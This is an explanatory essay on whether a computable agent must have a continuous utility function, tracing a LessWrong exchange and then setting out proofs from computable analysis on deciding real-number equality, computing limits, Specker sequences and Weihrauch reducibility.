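# Must a computable agent have a continuous utility function? Equality, limits and discontinuous preferences

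## The claim that a computing agent must have a continuous utility function

In decision theory, a utility function assigns each outcome a real number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists use these functions to describe how people choose, and writers on artificial intelligence use them to reason about how a machine that chooses well would behave. A utility function is continuous if it has no jumps, so that outcomes close enough together receive utilities that are close together. Some people hold that an agent running on a computer can only have a continuous utility function, based on a theorem from computable analysis, the branch of mathematics that studies computation with real numbers. If they are right, nobody could build an agent whose utility jumps when some quantity reaches an exact threshold.

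### The exchange on LessWrong

A short version of the argument appears in the comments under *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 for the reference site Arbital. The essay was posted on the forum LessWrong on 12 May 2019, according to the forum's index *Coherence Arguments*. Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Offered mushroom, this person pays a penny to have pineapple instead, swaps the pineapple for onion at no charge, then swaps the onion for mushroom, and so has the original pizza and a penny less. Yudkowsky argues from cases like this that an agent which avoids self-defeating trades must behave as if it had a utility function.

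A commenter, Said Achmiz, objected that Yudkowsky had defended only two of the four axioms needed for the best-known theorem on the subject, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The other two are completeness, which requires that the agent can compare any two options, and continuity, which requires that no lottery (a probability distribution over outcomes) is infinitely better or worse than another.

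Adele Lopez replied that the continuity axiom is reasonable because "all computable functions are continuous", and cited a theorem in an online text, apparently Weihrauch's *A Simple Introduction to Computable Analysis*. Another commenter, Chris_Leong, could not see how that might be true, and asked what stops a program from computing a function that approaches some value p from both sides of x = 1 but equals p + 1 at x = 1.

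The reply to Leong was that no program can, in general, decide whether two computable real numbers are equal or calculate the limit of an infinite sequence. This reasonably failed to persuade Leong, since the example needs only one function whose limits Leong already knows. Richard_Kennaway then added the missing step, that the program does not know in advance which x it will receive and so has to find out whether x is 1. If the digits begin 1.00000, a nonzero digit may still appear later, however many zeros the program has read. Leong noticed that this argument assumes, without saying so, that the number arrives as an endless string of digits. One could instead put a label in front of each number, giving the count of its digits, or −1 if they never end. A program could then recognise 1 immediately.

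Elsewhere in the thread, Lopez made the general argument that any agent we manage to build will presumably be computable, and so, to the extent that it uses utility functions, they will be continuous. The full argument, including the steps Lopez left implicit, is as follows.

1. Any agent that people manage to build is a computer.
2. If such an agent has a utility function, the agent computes that function.
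3. The function takes real numbers as inputs and gives real numbers as outputs.
4. Every computable function of real numbers is continuous.
5. Therefore the utility function of any agent that people manage to build is continuous.

The second premise is implicit in the phrase about "using" a utility function, and the third is not stated. Lopez also said that an agent with a discontinuous utility function would need unlimited time to work out how good its situation was if the world were exactly at a point where the function jumps. Lopez thought that someone might turn this into a concrete way of exploiting the agent, but did not construct one.

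Achmiz had asked about the continuity axiom, but the conclusion is about the continuity of the utility function. Lopez noticed this and added a correction to the first comment, saying that the two assumptions are different, though related. Lopez still guessed that computability would justify the axiom, but said that this needed checking. Achmiz doubted that the argument gave anyone a reason to have continuous preferences at all.

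### Turing machines and the halting problem

Much of the exchange depends on what "computable" means. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with an unlimited tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what the head does next. Given enough time and tape, a Turing machine can run any program written in an ordinary programming language. The American Mathematical Society's *Alan Turing and the Countability of Computable Numbers* explains how Turing used these machines to define the computable numbers, which a machine can calculate to any desired precision in a finite time. They include all fractions, √2, π and e. Each computable number needs a program, and all programs can be listed in order, so there are only as many computable numbers as whole numbers. Most real numbers have no such program, because no list can include all the reals.

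Turing also proved that there are well-defined questions that no program can answer. The most famous is the halting problem, which is to determine from a program's text and input whether the program will eventually stop.

Suppose that a program, the Decider, can always determine correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer can then use it to write a second program, the Contrarian, which takes the text of any program and uses the Decider to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the Decider outputs "stops", the Contrarian goes into an endless loop. If the Decider outputs "runs forever", the Contrarian stops. So when the Contrarian receives its own text, it does the opposite of what the Decider outputs. The Decider is therefore wrong about the Contrarian, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct, so no such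 program can exist.

Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but there is no general method for confirming that a program never halts. Halting is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that a program can confirm the property in finite time when it holds but may run forever when it does not.

Logos con carne's *Sideband 58 halt or not* (2015), a blog post on this proof, concludes that computers are limited to "the discrete world". That is too strong if it means that programs cannot work with numbers like π, because they can as long as they don't need all their digits at once.

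### Programs with endless inputs

A program cannot read all of an endless input before it answers, so it must base any answer on the finite part it has read so far. Suppose the input is an endless record of coin tosses, and the program must print 1 if the third toss is heads and 0 otherwise. It can answer correctly after reading three tosses, because no later toss affects the answer. Now suppose the program must print 1 if heads ever comes up and 0 if it never does. It can print 1 as soon as it reads heads, but it can never safely print 0, because a later toss might be heads.

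The blog Mathematics and Computation (2006) uses this to define continuity. A function from endless sequences to the answers 0 and 1 is continuous if its value depends on only finitely many terms of the sequence, and computably continuous if a program can also compute a bound on how many terms it needs. The third-toss function is computably continuous, with a bound of three. The function for whether heads ever comes up is not continuous, because no finite number of terms is enough to determine its value for the record with no heads. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, another LessWrong essay, applies the same reasoning to an agent's utilities. All but finitely many bits about a world can together make only a small difference to the value, because the computation reads only finitely many bits before it halts.

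A program has to receive a real number in some written form, called a name. A name of a real number is an endless sequence of rational numbers whose nth member lies within 2^-n of the real number. The first member may be off by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, and the tenth by at most 1/1024. A number has many names. For example, 1, 1, 1, ... and 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ... are both names of the number 1. A real number is computable if some program produces a name for it. Names can also come from other sources, such as an instrument that takes ever finer readings.

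Decimal digits cause trouble even in simple addition, though they look like the more natural choice. When a program adds 0.3333… and 0.6666… digit by digit, every column sums to 9, and the program cannot print even the first digit of the total. As long as the nines continue, a later pair of digits could still add up to 8, which would put the total below 1 and make its first digit 0, or to 10, which would put the total above 1 and make its first digit 1.

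Names avoid this difficulty. To find the nth member of a name for the sum, the program adds the members numbered n + 1 from the two inputs. Each is off by at most half of 2^-n, so their sum is off by at most 2^-n, as the definition requires. In *Exact real arithmetic*, Boehm, Cartwright and colleagues compared working software built on the two ideas. The version using rational approximations to any requested tolerance was surprisingly successful, while the version using endless streams of digits, which many programmers had favoured, was much less satisfactory.

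The addition example also shows a drawback of Leong's label, which lets a program recognise 1 but leaves it unable to add. Suppose that each number must begin with the count of its digits, or with −1. A program adding one third and two thirds must then print the total's label first, which requires determining whether the total is exactly 1. No finite number of digits is enough to settle this.

A real function is computable if one program turns any name of the input into a name of the output. Addition is an example with two inputs. The same program must work for every name of every input, including names that approach their number from one side.

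### Continuity and the step utility

A function is continuous if its output can be kept within any chosen margin of error by keeping the input close enough. For example, squaring 3 gives 9. Keeping the input within 0.016 of 3 keeps the output within 0.1 of 9, since 3.016 squared is about 9.096 and 2.984 squared is about 8.904. Keeping the input within 0.00016 of 3 keeps the output within 0.001 of 9.

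Suppose an agent needs one litre of fuel to get home, has no use for less, and gains nothing from more. Its utility is 0 for amounts below 1, and 1 for amounts of 1 or more. This step utility is about the simplest discontinuous utility function. Its value at 1 is 1, but amounts just under 1 have utility 0 however close they are, so no distance from 1 is small enough to guarantee a utility within a half of that value. Rescaling the utility does not remove the jump. Yudkowsky points out that multiplying a utility function by 9.2 leaves the behaviour it describes unchanged, and here it would make the jump 9.2 times as tall.

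A program can easily compute the step utility for most inputs. If the amount is 0.9 and every member of its name is 0.9, the fourth member guarantees an error of at most 1/16, so the amount is at most 0.9625 and the program can safely output 0. For 0.999 it has to read as far as the tenth member. The difficulty arises when the amount is exactly 1. Suppose its name is 1, 1, 1, and so on, and after twenty members the program outputs an estimate meant to be within a quarter of the true utility. The number 1 − 2^-20 has a name that begins with the same twenty members, and the program would give the same estimate on that name. But the utility of 1 is 1, while the utility of 1 − 2^-20 is 0, and no estimate is within a quarter of both. Reading more members doesn't help, because the same problem arises for a number closer to 1. Kennaway's remark about the zeros is the same argument in decimal digits,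 and with some care it extends to any function with a jump.

The step utility also illustrates Lopez's correction. *A Computable von Neumann Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, a philosophy paper, gives the standard rule for choosing between lotteries, which is to compare their expected utilities. An agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds the results, and prefers the lottery with the higher total. The agent with the step utility can follow this rule. Offered a choice between 0.9 litres for certain and a fair coin toss for 2 litres or nothing, it compares 0 with 1/2 and takes the toss. Its preferences satisfy the continuity axiom, which concerns the mixing of probabilities, even though its utility function jumps at 1 litre.

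If the pump delivers fuel only in whole millilitres and reports the count, the problem disappears, because the program can quickly check whether the count is at least 1000. The argument therefore relies heavily on its third premise, that utilities depend on real numbers which the agent can only approximate.

### The evidence that bears on the argument

People who discuss this argument easily confuse a utility function that no program can compute, a preference that no utility function can represent, and an agent that nobody can build. The step utility fits only the first description, since it is a well-defined function that represents the preferences of the driver who needs a litre. Achmiz raised the second when he objected that someone who violates the continuity axiom has no utility function, computable or not. His example was a lexicographic preference, which ranks options by one good first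 and uses a second good only to break exact ties. People dispute whether either of these makes an agent impossible to build.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises. Proofs about real numbers can settle the fourth premise and show which ways of writing numbers down it depends on. They can also show exactly what a program fails to do when it tests for equality or looks for a limit, but they can't establish whether an agent's goals involve real numbers in the first place. Theorems about preferences can establish which rankings have a utility function, and under what conditions someone can choose a continuous or a computable one. Thought experiments about unending futures, where an outcome is an endless sequence of events rather than a single quantity, test whether goals that people find sensible are discontinuous. If they are, the argument would be harder to accept, though not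 refuted.

The first three premises are partly about actual machines, so observation can provide evidence about them. Researchers can examine what a computer receives from its sensors and how it stores numbers. They can also train a learning program on a task with a sharp threshold and see what it does near that threshold.

The step from what an agent can compute to what it can value, or ought to, still needs philosophical argument. Philosophers already take a similar step with degrees of belief. Under the rule of countable additivity, the probability of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* proves that, on a broad class of spaces, no program can compute probabilities that add up properly for finite lists but break this rule for endless ones. It infers that bounded agents cannot have such degrees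 of belief, and that countable additivity is therefore the right norm of rationality for them. Lopez's argument needs an inference of the same form, from "no program can compute it" to "no agent we build can have it". Achmiz rejected the further step to how an agent should be.

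## Proofs that no program can always decide whether two real numbers are equal

The step utility causes trouble at 1 litre because the program has to find out whether the amount is exactly 1. Émile Borel noticed this difficulty around 1912, when he gave an informal definition of computable numbers and described equality as the first problem in their theory. If two computable numbers are unequal, enough precision will reveal it, but in general nobody knows in advance how much is enough. Rice (1954), in *Recursive real numbers*, proved what Borel had only observed, that no program decides equality for all computable real numbers. *Computability and analysis* (Avigad and Brattka, 2012) traces the history from Borel onward.

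It is enough to prove that no program can always decide whether a single real number is 0. Two numbers x and y are equal exactly when x − y is 0, and a program can compute a name of x − y from names of x and y.

### The proof from names

The argument about the step utility at 1 litre also works for equality. Suppose a program receives a name of a real number and must output either "zero" or "not zero". Given the name 0, 0, 0, and so on, a correct program eventually outputs "zero" after reading some finite number of members, say the first k. The number 2^-k isn't 0, but one of its names begins with k zeros and then continues 2^-k, 2^-k, and so on. The zeros are allowed because each is within 2^-k of the number. On this name the program reads the same k zeros and again outputs "zero", which is wrong. If a program instead keeps reading zeros forever, it never gives an answer for 0.

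This proof assumes only that the program answers after reading a finite part of the name. Even if the program could somehow solve the halting problem, it would still be wrong about 2^-k. In *Current Research Topics*, Pauly gives equality as a typical case of a wider pattern. Mathematicians usually use the halting problem to prove that a function on whole numbers is incomputable, but when a real function that arises naturally is incomputable, the cause is almost always a discontinuity.

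### The proof from the halting problem

One might object that the program has too little information. If it knew that the instruction "print 0 forever" generated the name, it could answer at once. An agent might similarly have a formula for a quantity instead of a stream of measurements. So suppose the program receives the code that generates the name.

For any machine M, let x be 2^-t if M halts at step t, and 0 if M never halts. This x is computable even if nobody knows whether M halts. To find the nth member of a name for x, a program runs M for n steps. If M halts at some step t during that run, the program outputs 2^-t, which equals x. If M is still running after n steps, the program outputs 0. The value of x is then either 0 or 2^-t for some t greater than n, so the error is less than 2^-n. For example, if M halts at step 5, the first four members are 0 and all the rest are 1/32.

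Anyone who has the text of M can write the code for x mechanically. If some program could decide from such code whether x = 0, it would also decide whether M halts, since x is 0 exactly when M runs forever. No program can do that for every M, so no program can decide equality from code. Ziegler's *Computability over the Reals* uses this construction to list one number for each machine and input. A single program computes the whole list, but a number on it differs from 0 exactly when its machine halts on its input.

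For any particular M, some program simply prints the correct answer. The proof shows that no single method works for every M. Even when M is short, the answer can be very hard to find. If M searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, x is 0, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove this.

The proof from names applies to an agent that measures a quantity ever more finely, and it holds however powerful the agent's computer is. The proof from the halting problem applies to an agent that has a complete description of the quantity, but it depends on the limits of Turing machines. A device that could solve the halting problem could use the code to test whether x = 0, by working out whether a search for a difference from 0 would ever succeed. Every number in both proofs is 0 or a power of 1/2, so the difficulty comes entirely from how the program receives the number.

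### What a program can confirm

A program can still confirm that two numbers differ. The nth members of their names are each off by at most 2^-n, so if those members are more than 2 × 2^-n apart, the numbers can't be equal. If the numbers differ, the program eventually finds such an n, and the larger member then belongs to the larger number. "x differs from y" and "x is less than y" are therefore both semi-decidable. If x and y are guaranteed to differ, the program can always determine their order.

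"x equals y" is not semi-decidable. If a program could confirm in finite time that two numbers are equal whenever they are, running it alongside the program that confirms difference would decide equality, because one of the two would always finish. But no program can decide equality. "x is at most y" is not semi-decidable either, because confirming both that x is at most y and that y is at most x would confirm that they are equal.

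The agent with the step utility can therefore confirm that an amount is less than 1 litre, and so has utility 0, or that it is more than 1 litre. If the amount is exactly 1 litre, the agent can confirm neither and waits forever, as Lopez said it would.

What a program can confirm also depends on which inputs are possible, so *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* (2022) defines semi-decidability relative to a set of possible inputs. Suppose the fuel pump delivers only whole millilitres, but the program receives the amount in litres, as a name. The name's eleventh member is off by at most 1/2048 of a litre, which is less than half a millilitre. Only one whole number of millilitres is that close, so the program can work out the exact amount and compare it with 1 litre.

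### Tests with some tolerance

When there is no such guarantee, a programmer can replace the exact test with a tolerant one that outputs either "x is above 0" or "x is below 0.01". At least one of these is true of every number, and both are true between 0 and 0.01. The program reads the eighth member of the name, which is off by at most 1/256, or about 0.0039. If that member is greater than 0.005, then x is greater than 0.001, so the program outputs "x is above 0". Otherwise x is less than 0.009, so it outputs "x is below 0.01". The program therefore always stops with a true output.

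Now let x be 0.005. Its name might have 0.004 as its eighth member, so the program outputs "x is below 0.01". Another name of the same number might have 0.006 there, so the program outputs "x is above 0". Both outputs are correct, but which one the program gives depends on the name. *Admissibly Represented Spaces and Qcb-Spaces* (2020) calls this kind of test a finite precision test and treats it as a multivalued function, which can allow several correct outputs for the same input.

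No program for this task can avoid this dependence on the name. Suppose the output depended only on the number. It would be "x is below 0.01" at 0 and "x is above 0" at 0.01. Halve the interval between them repeatedly, each time keeping a half whose two ends receive different outputs. The halves close in on a number c, and there are numbers arbitrarily close to c that receive a different output from c. Now run the program on a name of c whose members are twice as accurate as they need to be. It answers after reading some number k of members. Every number within 2^-(k+1) of c has a name that begins with the same k members, so the program gives all of those numbers the same output as c. This is a contradiction, because some of them receive the other output. Ziegler describes multivalued functions as unavoidable in computation with real numbers.

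An agent can use a tolerant test instead of the exact threshold in the step utility. It might set off for home after confirming "above 0.99 litres" and stay put after confirming "below 1 litre". With 0.995 litres in the tank, it might set off on one occasion and stay put on another because of tiny differences between its readings. Between 0.99 and 1 litre, the amount of fuel alone does not determine its behaviour, so no utility function of that amount alone fully describes it. The same can happen when an agent chooses between options of nearly equal value.

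The dependence on names doesn't always affect the final result. Pauly considers a continuous, strictly increasing function that is negative at 0 and positive at 1, and looks for its zero. The textbook method checks the sign at the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the zero, but a program may wait forever if the value at the midpoint is exactly 0. Pauly's program evaluates the function at both 0.3 and 0.7. At least one of these values is not 0, so the program waits until it has confirmed the sign of one of them. It can then discard at least three tenths of the interval and repeat the process on the rest. Different names may lead to different intervals, but the intervals always shrink to the same point.

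### Decimals and Turing's correction

Decimals cause trouble even with only one input. Escardó (2000), in *Introduction to exact numerical computation*, shows that a program multiplying 0.333... by 3 gets stuck in the same way as one adding 0.333... and 0.666..., because a later digit smaller or larger than 3 would change the first digit of the product. Multiplication by 3 is continuous, so the problem comes from the notation, as the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer discovered around 1920. Allowing negative digits, an idea Escardó credits to Cauchy in 1840, avoids the problem. After reading 0.3, the program can print "1.", and if the product is less than 1, it can print −1 as the next digit, reducing the total to 0.9.

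Writing amounts as decimals does not make the step utility computable if 1 can also be written as 0.999.... A program that reads only the digit before the decimal point would see 0 and wrongly conclude that the amount is less than 1. This method works only if something guarantees that the input never contains an endless run of nines, and Escardó notes that no computation can rule these out. When both forms are allowed, every function that a program can compute on decimals is still continuous, so a program still can't compute a jump, and it also can't multiply by 3.

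Turing ran into the same problem. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) defines a computable number as one whose decimal expansion a machine can write down, and works out the details with binary digits. A year later, *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem. A Correction* considered a rule that produces ever narrower intervals around a number, whose endpoints are fractions. Any number that has such a rule also has a machine that prints its digits, but no general method can turn the rule into the machine.

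His proof closely resembles the proof from the halting problem. It takes a machine that may or may not ever print a 0, and defines a number that is 1/2 if the machine never prints 0, and 1/2 − 2^-(m+3) if it first prints 0 at step m. Running the machine longer gives ever narrower intervals around this number. In binary, 1/2 is 0.1000..., while any positive number below 1/2 begins 0.0. Finding the first digit therefore requires determining whether the machine ever prints 0, and Turing had already proved that no general method can do this.

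A method that works for one number may still exist even if nobody can identify it. Turing's example was Euler's constant, about 0.577. If it is not a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2, a program can keep narrowing the interval containing it until each binary digit is certain. If it is such a fraction, its binary digits end in zeros, and a simple machine can print them. Turing concluded that a suitable machine must exist, but that nobody could yet describe one because nobody knew which case was true.

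Turing solved the problem by changing the notation for computable numbers without changing which numbers are computable. Apart from a whole-number part, each number becomes an endless sum of the terms 2/3, (2/3)^2, (2/3)^3 and so on, each with a plus or minus sign. These sums range from −2 to 2. If the first sign is plus, the sum can be anything from −2/3 to 2, and if it is minus, anything from −2 to 2/3. Because these ranges overlap, a machine can choose the first sign with a test that tolerates small errors. With ordinary binary digits, the ranges for a first digit of 0 and a first digit of 1 meet only at 1/2, so the machine would need an exact comparison. Turing credited Brouwer with the use of overlapping intervals. Miller, in *Degrees of Unsolvability of Continuous Functions*, remarks that the new notation was suitable for studying computable functions of real numbers, although Turing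 did not go on to study them.

In *The Real Number Structure is Effectively Categorical*, Peter Hertling proved that a program can translate between any two notations for the real numbers in which programs can do arithmetic, confirm strict inequalities and find the limits of sequences that converge at a known rate. Equality can therefore be decidable only in a notation where programs lack at least one of these abilities.

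### Definitions by cases

Programs can compute many functions whose definitions depend on a comparison that no program can always make. Escardó's example is the smaller of two numbers, which is x if x is at most y, and y otherwise. A program that first tried to decide whether x is at most y might never finish if they are equal. A program can instead output the smaller of the nth members of the two sequences, which is off by at most 2^-n.

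Escardó generalises this to any definition that gives one value y when x is less than a threshold t and another value z when x is greater than t, provided that y and z are equal whenever x = t. Suppose we want the result to within 0.01. A program can try to confirm that x differs from t and, at the same time, try to confirm that y and z are less than 0.005 apart. If x differs from t, the first attempt succeeds and shows which value to use. If x = t, then y = z and the second attempt succeeds, so the program can output y to within 0.005 without determining how x compares with t.

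Escardó's own version uses infinite binary strings with the digits −1, 0 and 1. It relies on a theorem that one program can rewrite any pair of these strings, without changing the numbers they represent, so that the two strings are identical whenever the numbers are equal. This doesn't make equality decidable, because no program can confirm in finite time that two infinite strings are identical.

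So an agent's utility function can have a threshold and still be computable. Suppose the driver gets some benefit from smaller amounts of fuel, so that utility equals the amount up to 1 litre and stays at 1 after that. Because the two rules agree at 1 litre, a program can compute this function. The step utility's two rules give 0 and 1 at the threshold, so the method fails there. Escardó attributes failures of this kind to "topological rather than recursion-theoretic reasons". That is, they happen because different inputs can be close together, as in the proof from names, and a computer that could solve the halting problem would not remove them.

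### Numbers with exact codes

Neither proof applies if the program receives numbers in a suitable exact code. For example, it can receive fractions as pairs of whole numbers and compare 2/6 with 3/9 by checking whether 2 × 9 equals 6 × 3. Something similar works for algebraic numbers, which are the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. The code for each one consists of an equation and an interval that contains only one of its solutions, so √2 could be coded as x^2 = 2 and the interval from 1 to 2. *Algorithmic homeomorphism of 3-manifolds as a corollary of geometrization* (2015), a topology paper that needs exact tests, states that programs can do arithmetic on coded real algebraic numbers, decide their order, and compute ever closer approximations to them.

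For example, √2 + √3 and √(5 + 2√6) are both about 3.146. A program given only increasingly accurate approximations of the two numbers could compare them forever without finding a difference or being able to rule one out. But both numbers are solutions of x^4 − 10x^2 + 1 = 0, which has only one solution between 3 and 4, so they are equal.

In *When is it appropriate to treat isomorphism as identity?*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Bauer (2009) uses this difference to explain why a program can count the distinct roots of any polynomial whose coefficients are fractions, but not of every polynomial with real coefficients. If the coefficients are fractions, the roots are algebraic, so a program can decide which of them are equal. But the equation x^2 = c, where c is a real number, has one solution if c is 0 and two if c is positive, so counting the solutions would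 require deciding whether c is 0.

If amounts of fuel are given as exact codes, a program can compute the step utility at each of them, including 1. But the input must already be in codes, because no program can compute them from names, even if every number is a fraction. A program that could do this could also decide whether a name stands for 0 or for 2^-k, which the proof from names shows is impossible.

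## Proofs that a program cannot in general find the limit of a sequence

The reply to Leong also claimed that no program can, in general, calculate the limit of an infinite sequence. A sequence converges to a limit if its terms eventually stay within any chosen distance of that number, as 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on converge to 1. An agent would need to calculate limits if, for example, it could only estimate the value of an outcome through an endless series of improving guesses. Turing remarked in 1936 that a computable sequence might keep rising without ever passing some bound and still have a limit that no program can compute, but he gave no proof. Avigad and Brattka credit the proof to Ernst Specker, who published it in 1949.

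### A computable sequence with an uncomputable limit

Number all Turing machines 0, 1, 2 and so on, and start each one on a blank tape. At stage n, run machines 0 to n for n steps each, and add up 2^-(i+1) for every machine i that has halted. Machine 0 adds 1/2 if it has halted, machine 1 adds 1/4, and machine 2 adds 1/8. The sums at successive stages form a Specker sequence, and Ziegler gives almost the same one.

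Suppose there are only four machines. Machine 0 halts at step 50, machine 1 never halts, machine 2 halts at step 1, and machine 3 halts at step 6.

| Stage | Machines in the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | none | 0 |
| 2 to 5 | 2 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 6 to 49 | 2 and 3 | 3/16 = 0.1875 |
| 50 onwards | 0, 2 and 3 | 11/16 = 0.6875 |

Machine 2 enters the sum only at stage 2, because stage 1 covers only machines 0 and 1. The sum then stays at 0.1875 for 44 stages, and nothing in those stages indicates that it will jump to 0.6875.

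With the full list of machines, a program can still compute every sum, since each stage takes a finite number of steps. The sums never fall, because a machine that has halted stays halted. They never exceed 1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1. A sequence that never falls and has an upper bound converges, so the sums have a limit, L. The binary digits of L show which machines halt. For the four machines, the limit is 0.1011 in binary, with a 0 in the second place because machine 1 runs forever.

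A program that could compute L could decide the halting problem. Suppose we know that the limit for the four machines is within 1/16 of 0.7, so it is at most 0.7625. At stage 50 the sum is 0.6875. Machine 1 never halts, because halting later would add 0.25 and bring the sum to 0.9375, which is more than the limit can be.

For machine i in the full list, the program approximates L to within 2^-(i+3). It then runs the stages until the sum is greater than this approximation minus 2^-(i+2), which eventually happens because the sums converge to L. The sum is then less than 2^-(i+1) below L. Machine i would add 2^-(i+1), so if it is not yet in the sum, it never halts. This procedure would decide the halting problem, which no program can do, so no program can compute L.

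This result goes further than the proofs about equality, in which each number was computable but comparing them was not. Here no program produces a name for L itself, even though L is precisely defined.

### The missing rate

The sums lack a modulus of convergence, which is a rule that takes any desired accuracy and gives a stage from which all the terms lie within that accuracy of each other. Turing had this idea in 1936 and pointed out that a sequence with a computable modulus has a computable limit. To find the nth member of a name for the limit, a program uses the modulus to find a stage from which the terms are within 2^-(n+1) of each other. The term at that stage is within 2^-(n+1) of the limit. The program computes this term to within another 2^-(n+1), so the total error is at most 2^-n.

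Turing used this result to show that π and e are computable. The series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 and so on converges to π, and stopping after any term leaves an error smaller than the next term, so 200 terms guarantee an accuracy of 0.01. The series 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 and so on converges to e, and needs only five terms for the same accuracy. Despite the difference in speed, a program can compute both limits because it can calculate how many terms a given accuracy requires.

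A rate of convergence that works for some inputs may not work for others. The first ten terms of the series 1 + x + x^2 + ... add up to within 0.002 of the limit if x is 1/2, but it takes more than a thousand terms if x is 0.99. Avigad and Brattka note that Turing made a mistake of this kind. He claimed that a power series with computable coefficients always has a sum that is a computable function throughout the interior of its interval of convergence, but computable coefficients guarantee a computable rate only on ranges that stop short of the interval's ends.

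For the four machines, a modulus must return stage 50 or later for an accuracy of 1/4. For the full list, it would have to give, for each machine, a time by which the machine will have halted if it ever halts. No program can compute such times, even as overestimates. Skipping some of the terms doesn't help, because the remaining ones converge to the same L, and a computable modulus for them would make L computable.

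### Sequences with computable limits

No program can find the limit of every convergent sequence from its terms, even if every limit is computable. Consider sequences that are all zeros, or that begin with zeros and then switch permanently to ones, so that each converges to 0 or 1. Suppose that a program receives the terms one at a time and must estimate the limit to within 1/4. If every term is 0, the program must output an estimate within 1/4 of 0 after reading some finite number k of terms. It gives the same estimate for the sequence that begins with k zeros and continues with ones, but the limit of that sequence is 1.

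Any finite beginning of a sequence can continue towards a different limit in this way, so no program can find the limits of all these sequences. As with the proof from names, even a computer that could solve the halting problem would fail if it were given only the terms. Each sequence has a computable modulus, since its terms stop changing at some stage, but the program isn't given that stage.

### Guesses that converge

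A number is limit-computable if a program can produce successive guesses that converge to it, even if there is no known point at which they are close enough. L is an example. Ziegler states that these are exactly the numbers a program could compute with a device that solves the halting problem. Given a computable sequence of guesses, the program can use the device to check whether a search for a later guess more than 0.01 away would ever succeed. If so, it checks the next guess. Because the guesses converge, it eventually reaches a guess within 0.01 of every later one. In the other direction, a program without the device can treat every machine as running forever until that machine halts. It may have to restart its calculation whenever one does, but any given accuracy depends on only finitely many machines, so the results converge.

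The same idea applies to functions if a program may revise its output. For the step utility, the program can guess 1 and change its guess to 0 if it confirms that the amount is below 1 litre. It revises at most once, and its final guess is always right. If the amount is exactly 1 litre, the first guess is right, but no finite reading can rule out a later revision.

An agent whose guesses converge will eventually have estimates as accurate as it likes, but it can't tell when it has reached that point. This matters if it has to make an irreversible choice. Suppose it is choosing between an outcome worth 0.5 and one whose value is the limit for the four machines. If it relies on its latest guess at stage 49, it chooses the outcome worth 0.5, although the other is worth 0.6875. At stage 50 the guess rises above 0.5, and because these guesses never fall, the agent can then be certain that the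 second outcome is better. But if the limit were below 0.5, the agent could never be certain of this from the guesses alone.

The best-known limit of this kind is mathematician Gregory Chaitin's halting probability. Suppose a computer reads a program one binary digit at a time, and a fair coin toss determines each digit. The halting probability is the chance that the computer eventually halts. No complete program can be the beginning of another, so a program of k digits has probability 2^-k. If the only programs that halted were 10 and 110, the halting probability would be 1/4 + 1/8, or 3/8.

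A program can approximate the halting probability from below by running all programs of up to n digits for n steps and adding the probabilities of those that have halted. These sums rise and never exceed 1, as in the Specker sequence. The first n binary digits of the halting probability determine which programs of up to n digits halt. Once the sum reaches the number given by those digits, no other program of up to n digits can halt, because it would push the sum above the halting probability. Each digit of L, by contrast, shows only whether one machine halts.

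### How equality and limits compare

Mathematicians compare uncomputable tasks by imagining devices that perform them. One task is at most as hard as another if a program can perform the first by preparing an input, using a device for the other task once, and working out the answer from the result. This relation is called Weihrauch reducibility.

A program can use a device that finds limits to test whether x equals y. The program prepares a sequence whose nth term is 1 if the first n members of the names of x and y are compatible with x = y, and 0 otherwise. The limit is 1 if the numbers are equal and 0 if they differ.

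An equality test is not enough to find limits. Suppose a program could compute L by using an equality device once. The device would return only "yes" or "no", so a programmer could replace it with the correct answer. We might not know which answer is correct, but one of the two resulting programs would compute L without the device, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any finite number of tests.

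Infinitely many equality tests, carried out in parallel, would be enough to find a limit. In the proof from the halting problem, each machine has a number that is 0 exactly when the machine never halts. Testing whether each of these numbers is 0 gives all the binary digits of L. Pauly and Steinberg (2015) state in *Comparing representations for function spaces in computable analysis* that finding limits is exactly as hard as carrying out infinitely many equality tests in parallel. They also list two tasks of intermediate difficulty. Each task in this table is strictly harder than the one above it.

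| Task | Equality tests needed | Revisions by a guessing program |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether two real numbers are equal | One | At most one |
| Find the smallest member of an endless list of whole numbers | Finitely many, with the number fixed before testing starts | No more than the first number in the list |
| Find the limit of a convergent sequence of whole numbers | Finitely many, with no number fixed in advance | Finitely many, with no bound known in advance |
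| Find the limit of a convergent sequence of real numbers | Infinitely many | Possibly endless, although the guesses converge |

If the list of whole numbers begins with 7, for example, a program can guess 7 and lower its guess whenever a smaller number appears. It lowers its guess at most seven times. Seven equality tests are also enough, one for each number from 0 to 6, to check whether it ever appears.

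Each extra test adds power. *Weihrauch Degrees, Omniscience Principles and Weak Computability* (2009) shows that a guessing program never needs to revise its output more than k times for k parallel tests, but may need k + 1 revisions for k + 1 tests. *Weihrauch degrees without roots* (2023) proves that each extra test also adds power when the tests run one after another, so that earlier answers can affect later questions.

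The ranking depends on how often a program uses the device, so it can separate problems that are equivalent in constructive mathematics, where a proof that something exists must provide a way to find it. *Constructive Reverse Mathematics* (2018) shows that a principle corresponding to the equality test is equivalent to the statement that every bounded rising or falling sequence converges, but its proof applies the principle infinitely many times.

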